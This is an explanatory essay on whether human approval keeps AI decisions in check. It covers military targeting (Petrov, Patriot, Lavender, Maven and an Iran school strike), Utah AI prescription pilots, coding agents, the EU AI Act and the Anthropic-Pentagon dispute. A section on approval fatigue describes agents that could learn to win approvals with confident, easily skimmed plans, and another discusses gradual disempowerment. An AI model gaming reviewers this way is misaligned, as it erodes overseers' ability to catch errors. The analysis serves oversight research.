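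The simulated players also agreed with each other too easily. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the players' decisions. This suggests that replacing a group of officials with a model could remove some of the disagreement that makes people reconsider. If an army used copies of one model in many places, they could also all make the same mistake at once.

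Those models are now several generations old, so their choices are weak evidence of what current ones would do. A game also can't show which side was right, because the decisions were never tested in a real crisis. People may be more cautious or more frightened in a real war than in a game.

### From the laboratory to combat

The aircraft experiments are unusual because the researchers know the correct answer. In combat, an operator may never learn whether the people in a destroyed vehicle were soldiers, so she can't easily tell how reliable the machine is. Participants in the simulator and aircraft experiments also got practice with feedback, while an operator may have to judge new software without any.

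The stakes were also very low, since the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course and their mistakes killed no one. Fear, exhaustion or a commander who wants more targets could make real operators more dependent on a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overruling a system should not harm anyone's career, which would be difficult to guarantee in a unit under pressure to act quickly.

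Other differences favour real operators, who may have months of training, several sources of information and colleagues to consult, and who can sometimes wait for a better view. The students in the simulator had accurate gauges to check, but only ten minutes of practice and nobody to consult. Their 65% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a trained targeting team would approve a bad strike.

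An enemy's deception is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Researchers decided when the advice would be wrong, often at random, but an enemy would try to cause errors that both the machine and its operator would miss. A decoy that the software identifies as a tank may also look like one on the operator's screen. Checking the picture again would not help her much, because she would need evidence from another source.

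## What has human approval achieved in war?

Soldiers have sometimes overruled a mistaken machine in time and sometimes acted on its mistake. Nobody knows how often each happens, because armies rarely publish cases in which an operator overruled the machine. In the known cases, the outcome seems to depend a lot on whether the person had any evidence from another source.

### Petrov's false alarm

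Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, watching for American missiles. A new satellite warning system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

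Petrov later gave interviewers several reasons for his doubts. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, because it would leave the Soviet Union with most of its weapons and a strong reason to retaliate. He did not trust the satellite system, which was new. Radar operators had seen no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. He also said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues would probably have reported an attack. Even so, he told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50.

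The Petrov case is the strongest support for leaving the final decision to humans, but the public record of it is thin. It comes mostly from Petrov and from a general who described the incident after the Soviet Union fell. The record also can't show what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the warning. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch decision needed confirmation from several systems. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim may still be true.

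Petrov's best reason would not have helped him reject a false warning of a larger attack. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers ruled out an attack within minutes by checking the original data from satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. With this second source, they didn't need a theory about how the Soviet Union would start a war.

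### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units operating the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew checked for the coded signal that friendly aircraft send, got no reply and fired. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

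Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had covered false alarms only briefly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and the two men on board would have lived. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew on the ground.

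In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot operators had learned to trust the system's largely automatic software. It recommended giving operators more control. By its count, Patriots faced nine enemy ballistic missiles in a campaign of about 41,000 coalition sorties. A system that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real missiles.

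Petrov had reasoned that way, starting from how unlikely the attack was. The Patriot crew had less time and believed that the missile was heading toward them. This looks like the automation bias seen in the flight-simulator experiments, although the crew did check one other source, the friendly signal, which also failed.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army had approved wide use of Lavender's results after a check of several hundred names found the system about 90% accurate.

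One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. That would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman whose phone records resembled a fighter's or a man who shared a fighter's name. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

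The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met the army's rules and international law.

The two accounts can't both be entirely right. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have no approval logs to check. But the rules may have required an independent examination while officers under pressure did much less. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, so it is a poor estimate of the average, but it illustrates how brief a review can be and still count as a human decision.

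### From sensor data to strike order

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, is the US military's main software for finding and attacking targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. Maven collects drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 sources in 2024.
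2. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts can confirm or correct its labels.
3. The system lists targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance. Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024 and helps with this kind of work.
4. A user picks a target, and the software suggests which forces could strike it, comparing distance, fuel and time.
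5. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.
6. The system reviews damage reports and produces a new list.

A person can approve every strike under this arrangement. But the software has already influenced which targets the person sees and in what order.

Maven saves a lot of work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the programme, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them worse. This is plausible, since analysts who spend less time collecting data can spend more time thinking about it, but CSIS's figures cover speed and staffing, not mistaken targets.

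### A target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the Maven software helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) makes the stronger claim that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The software may only have ranked some of them, since a building could already have been on an American list for years.

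A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day works out at one every 86 seconds. This is the average gap between targets, not the time that anyone spent reviewing each one. If several teams work in parallel, each has longer. With N teams working around the clock on D targets a day, the time available for each target is:

T = N × 86,400 / D seconds

The table uses two invented team numbers to show how much this matters. The figure of 13,000 targets comes from an official count for the first 38 days, and the 5,000 comes from a claim in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* about Maven's capacity.

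| Targets | Average gap | Time per target, 20 teams | Time per target, 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days (342 a day) | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 in a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 5,000 in a day | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 29 minutes |

Much of the reviewing also took place before the war. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the military had built its target lists over decades, and people would normally have reviewed planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The first day's pace is therefore not proof that anyone rushed an approval.

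If the number of targets rose from 1,000 to 5,000 a day with the same number of reviewers, the time available to review each one would fall by four-fifths. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators already had very little time to review targets. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

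### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157, and Iranian state media reported 182.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances to the school by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Eight munitions experts who watched a video of the attack said it appeared to show an American Tomahawk, a missile that neither Iran nor Israel has, hitting a building near the school.

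That is strong evidence of an American strike. The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials, who told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry blamed the United States and old targeting data. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the main target database, had labelled the school a military site.

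An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

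CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, by Cohen, reports a worse failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on some targets, including the school, was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

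If this is right, the commanders disregarded a computer's advice to check again, whereas Petrov doubted a computer's alarm. A rule that a human makes the final decision lets a person do either.

### How much was the AI's fault?

Officials have given different explanations for the error. In March some told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that named reliance on Maven as a contributing factor, along with old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline of International Business Times UK's article on the review, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), goes much further than the reported findings. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call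 in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

These accounts are compatible. Maven could have taken a wrong label from the database, ranked the building as a military target and recommended it. The original mistake would then be human, and the software would have quickly passed it on to people who trusted the list.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that in March the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called Iran the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. Both statements could be true. But if Palantir takes credit for the speed of the campaign, it should also have to answer for what people stopped checking because of it.

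Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*. (Those policies, and the Pentagon's objections to them, are a separate dispute.)

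Amodei is probably right that a person made the final decision at Minab. Retired General David Petraeus believes so too, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. If they are right, human approval was in place and didn't protect the children. Whoever approved the target may have judged sensibly from a file that described a naval base. They could not have learned that it was a school just by resisting automation bias. They needed correct information, which was easy to find, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

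### What the Pentagon has not published

An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings on the Iran school strike in April. Democratic senators and other lawmakers demanded their release in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

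The public therefore doesn't know who approved the school as a target, what that person saw on the screen, or whether anyone carried out "target vetting", which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence and is optional under American doctrine. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If commanders skipped it, Minab is mainly evidence about what happens without a proper human check, but if they did it and still failed to identify the school, the case counts more heavily against the final-decision argument.

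The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and started using more AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the software checks the target database against an independent source, such as commercial maps, and sends any mismatch to a person. Reviewers would then have a second source, as American officers did in 1979. But commanders could probably still bypass the software's warnings if they were able to bypass the earlier ones.

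### Which cases become public?

Minab does not show that human approval is useless, because if an officer removes a clinic from a target list, no reporter writes about it. Such removals presumably happen, since Albergotti's military experts said that the school would have been removed from the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

To judge what human approval has achieved, outsiders would need to know how many recommended targets reviewers rejected and why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers of 13,000 targets wrongly approved ten. The news coverage would look much the same whether they had also rejected 500 bad targets, saving many lives, or had rejected only five and approved nearly everything.

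Some failures also stay hidden. Britain investigated the loss of the Tornado because the dead were its own airmen, but when a missile kills a family in a place that investigators can't reach, the army may record the strike as a success.

These cases also do not show that people would do better without the machines. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

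Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depended less on whether a human or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. After a notable strike, analysts would almost always do a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July, more than four months after Minab, nobody had ordered one. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

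## Will people keep the final say in civilian use?

In most civilian work, people keep the right to overrule a machine but use it on fewer and fewer decisions. A clinic or software company usually starts by having someone approve everything a new system proposes. If the system does well, staff handle only the cases it refers to them, and eventually check just a sample of finished work.

Whether people keep the final say depends largely on cost. Suppose a reviewer takes three minutes to check each recommendation and never misses an error. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, she finds an error every half hour on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, she finds one every 50 hours. Her employer then pays 100 times as much for each error she catches, and she has to stay alert for more than a working week to catch it.

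### An acne prescription in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 is an unusually clear example of these stages. It lets software from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe much the same ones:

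| Patients | What physicians do | What they can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it | A wrong prescription, before it does any harm |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A wrong treatment, after some days of use |
| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every side effect or referral to a human | Mainly a mistake that affects many patients |

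ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different version, with one physician at first, then daily reviews and finally a weekly sample. The regulator and the company agree with each other, so their version is more likely to be right.

A patient's skin might react badly to tretinoin, one of the creams the software can prescribe. In the first stage, a physician who spots the risk can choose something else. In the second, the patient might use the cream for a week before anyone looks at her case. In the third, there is a 90% chance that no physician looks at her case unless she reports a problem.

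The monthly sample is better at finding repeated mistakes. If the software makes the same mistake with *k* patients in a month, the chance that a random 10% sample includes at least one of them is about:

1 − 0.9^k

That is 10% for one patient, 52% for seven and 90% for 22. The last stage can therefore protect future patients from a systematic fault, provided the physician recognises the mistake, but perhaps 20 people will already have received the wrong treatment.

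Fixed rules fill some of the gap. At every stage, the software must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, and it can't prescribe pills. But the rules depend partly on what patients report. A woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant would get through, though a physician reading the same questionnaire would probably miss the pregnancy too.

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. But a physician who approves the software's choice without much thought also counts as agreeing, so automation bias would raise the agreement rate and hasten the end of full review. Having physicians write their own prescriptions before seeing the software's choice would make the rate more reliable.

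A lack of serious harm early on is also weak evidence that the software is safe. If the software seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100 patients. By 500 patients, that chance would fall below 1%.

Acne creams are a sensible place to run this experiment because most mistakes are mild and easy to undo. After a severe adverse event, the company has to return to full physician review. Every prescription is issued under a physician's licence, so patients have someone to hold responsible. In the last stage, though, that physician may never have looked at the case, in which case no person has decided that the patient should have the cream.

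### How quickly should review loosen?

Utah's earlier pilot caused more controversy. In January 2026 the state agreed to let software from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In a letter that April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

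The state has also tightened the conditions for ending that review. Originally, Doctronic could end it after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 within each group of medicines. Under the old rule, the software could have qualified mostly on one kind of drug and then handled another without that review. The early results are encouraging, since reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides from the State of Utah.

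The Utah Department of Commerce sets a stricter standard for a third pilot, which covers psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians check in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they check afterwards.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that designs like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous". They do, but that is the purpose of the pilots. If physicians had to approve every prescription forever, the software would save much less of their time, and patients who struggle to get an appointment would benefit less. The pilots should be judged on whether the evidence at each stage justifies the next one. A few hundred cases may be enough for a cream, but they would be too few for a drug that rarely but seriously harms people.

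### Software agents

Programmers have gone through similar stages much faster, with no regulator deciding when to move on. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default for many new Claude Code sessions in August 2026, experienced users had stopped approving each step, though they still intervened during complex work.

It is hard to tell how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them, because an approval record doesn't show whether the person read the request. A 95% approval rate could mean that the agent does excellent work or that the user is too tired to check it. The time people take is more informative. If a programmer keeps approving at the same rate but spends less time on each request, or no more time on a complicated request than on a simple one, she has probably stopped checking properly.

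Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct the work and review the results.

If output grows enough, people are unlikely to review every line. Suppose an engineer used to check a day's code in one hour and now produces 45 times as much with an agent's help. Checking a day's code at the same speed would take 45 hours. She would have to read much faster, rely on automated tests and other AI systems, or leave a lot of code unread. Checking some code less carefully is reasonable, since a mistake in an internal chart matters less than one in a security system, and people can concentrate on the security system.

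But an engineer who only directs the work catches different mistakes from one who reads the code. If she asks for a payment page and tries it out, she will notice a missing button but may not notice that the page also stores card numbers where a thief could find them. Missed mistakes matter even more at an AI company, because some of the code helps build the next model, which people will also have to oversee.

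### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get their own work done while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become less able to recognise mistakes.

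The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the last part of this argument in 1983. She described an "irony of automation" in which a reliable machine leaves its operator with only the rare, difficult cases and less and less practice at handling them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train it to get more of them. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent could learn to produce plans like that, even without any intention to deceive.

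Mitchell and colleagues review existing research and report no new experiment. The most relevant evidence concerns experienced programmers, who tended to trust that an agent would follow its plan and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is less direct, including programmers' own accounts of boredom and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this measures how many harmful actions people wrongly approve. The paper also presents the feedback loop as a possibility, which Mitchell and colleagues have not observed in a deployed agent.

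The case for fatigue is therefore fairly strong, while the case for lasting damage to people's abilities is still tentative.

They suggest that developers group related actions into one review, request permission only for decisions that need a person, and ask people to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest that employers schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and keep reviewers separate from people who benefit from a quick approval.

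One especially useful idea is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Utah, for example, could add some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage, provided that none could reach a patient. If the physicians approved them, 95% agreement would mean very little. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may help when real errors are rare. But employers could use the results to monitor and punish staff.

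Some people expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. A harder problem for the proposals is that people tend to dislike systems that slow them down, so a company that adds useful friction may annoy its customers.

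### Europe's legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and ignore, override or stop it.

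Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight it requires depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system acts, so reviewing a sample could be enough in some cases. The strictest rule covers remote identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watch list. At least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate checks is sensible because simply adding a second person did not reduce errors in the flight-simulator experiments.

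The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 would start to apply well over a year after Claude Code's auto mode became the default.

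The law also has large gaps. An ordinary coding agent usually doesn't count as high-risk. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a duty that covers software for sorting job applications might not apply to a European army's targeting software.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions over to AI.

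Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both said humans should stay in charge. The Straits Times quotes them warning of a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

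He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. However, Amodei's reply did not address his own earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

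The companies' stated positions differ less than one might expect from their quarrel. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. All of these companies sell AI that acts without approval for each step, and nobody in the dispute proposed that they stop.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but the two categories overlap. Deciding one person's claim for disability benefits looks like a task, but if the same software decides every claim in the country, the way it weighs medical evidence becomes the country's benefits policy, even if no legislator chose it. Driving has the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone has to decide how much to slow traffic to protect pedestrians. The distinction doesn't mean much unless elected officials understand the rule the software applies and can change it.

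### Would machines decide better?

The main argument for delegation is that a human veto can do harm. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI is better than a person at a task, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone. For decisions about medical treatment or an emergency stop on a motorway, insisting on human approval could lead to deaths.

This argument is strong where people can measure the results. A city can compare crashes per kilometre with and without human drivers. But Utah's agreement rates can't support it, because the physicians' decisions are the standard. If the software were better than the physicians, some of its best decisions would count as disagreements. To show that the software decides better, someone would have to compare how patients' skin responds when the software decides and when physicians decide.

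The argument is much weaker for governing. People disagree about how to trade lower taxes against better hospitals, so there is no agreed measure of which decision is better. Citizens may also reasonably want a say even if an expert system would choose more wisely, for the same reason they don't let economists appoint the government. Giving a machine a task while keeping the power to take it back avoids some of these problems, but only if people can still tell when to take it back.

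### Losing influence without a handover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI seizes power and nobody decides to hand it over. Companies and governments respond to people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work and generates more of the revenue, they have less reason to care what people want. Citizens could still vote, but strikes, boycotts and refusals to serve would be less effective.

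These losses could also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to lobby for laws that favour more of it, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to resist. Each decision to automate might be sensible for the company or agency that makes it, especially if its rivals are automating too.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future, which means facing the choice as one's own, and drifting into it through inertia or circumstance. A student who follows an AI system's ranking of careers may appear to choose a career while mostly drifting into it. A legislature could drift in the same way by approving one useful automated service after another.

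The argument for gradual disempowerment rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. The civilian cases so far support only part of it, because they show people no longer reviewing particular tasks but don't show them losing political power. Voters can also demand limits well before AI replaces most workers, and democracies have protected many people whose work the state doesn't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote in countries that still depend on human workers and soldiers, so their example doesn't show what would happen if that dependence ended.

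Reversing these steps requires both legal authority and enough trained people to take the work back. Nolla's pilot is small enough that Utah could put physicians back in charge almost immediately. If the software had treated most of the state's acne patients for ten years, and clinics had trained and hired fewer dermatologists as a result, putting physicians back in charge would leave many patients waiting. Officials would then face pressure to keep the software running, even after a serious mistake.

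## Who sets the limits when a company sells AI to the military?

Anthropic let the US military use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When the company refused, the Trump administration tried to bar it from all government work. By the autumn, a court in California had ruled against the government and an appeals court in Washington had ruled in its favor.

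### The two exclusions

Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The two exclusions were in force throughout.

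The limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off after delivery. If an officer had used Claude to compile files on a million Americans, the company would probably have learned about it from news reports.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The term lets the military use a model for any purpose the law permits.

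Dario Amodei explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

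### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

He threatened two penalties that are hard to reconcile. Labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk would treat its product as too dangerous for the military to use, but invoking the Defense Production Act would treat it as so important that the government could compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

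Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would stop a company that sells to the military from using Claude even for unrelated work such as payroll.

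The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said he thought they were "very close". By then the United States had been at war with Iran for several days, using targeting software that reportedly still included Claude.

The US government normally reserves the label for suppliers tied to opponents such as China, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

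### Two lawsuits, two answers

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two procurement laws, and challenges under each law go to a different court. Anthropic (2026) explained this in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A procurement law that began as a 2010 measure against sabotage of military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
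| What else the court reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Nothing outside the 2018 label |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. The Pentagon's reasons also changed during the case. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it did not have the access to do this, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

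The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without recording any supply-chain concern. The email of 4 March also casts doubt on the government's claim, since officials who truly feared sabotage would have had little reason to hurry towards a new contract with Anthropic.

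The D.C. Circuit's majority gave Hegseth's judgment much more weight. It held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the judges saw balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's job. When they refused to suspend the label in April, they had weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military purchasing during a war.

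Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested AI's unpredictability helped justify the label. Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If a model is so unpredictable that the Pentagon can't trust its maker, it is hard to see why the Pentagon should want the model to choose targets alone.

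Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) sets out the complaint that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words described the threats the law was meant to address.

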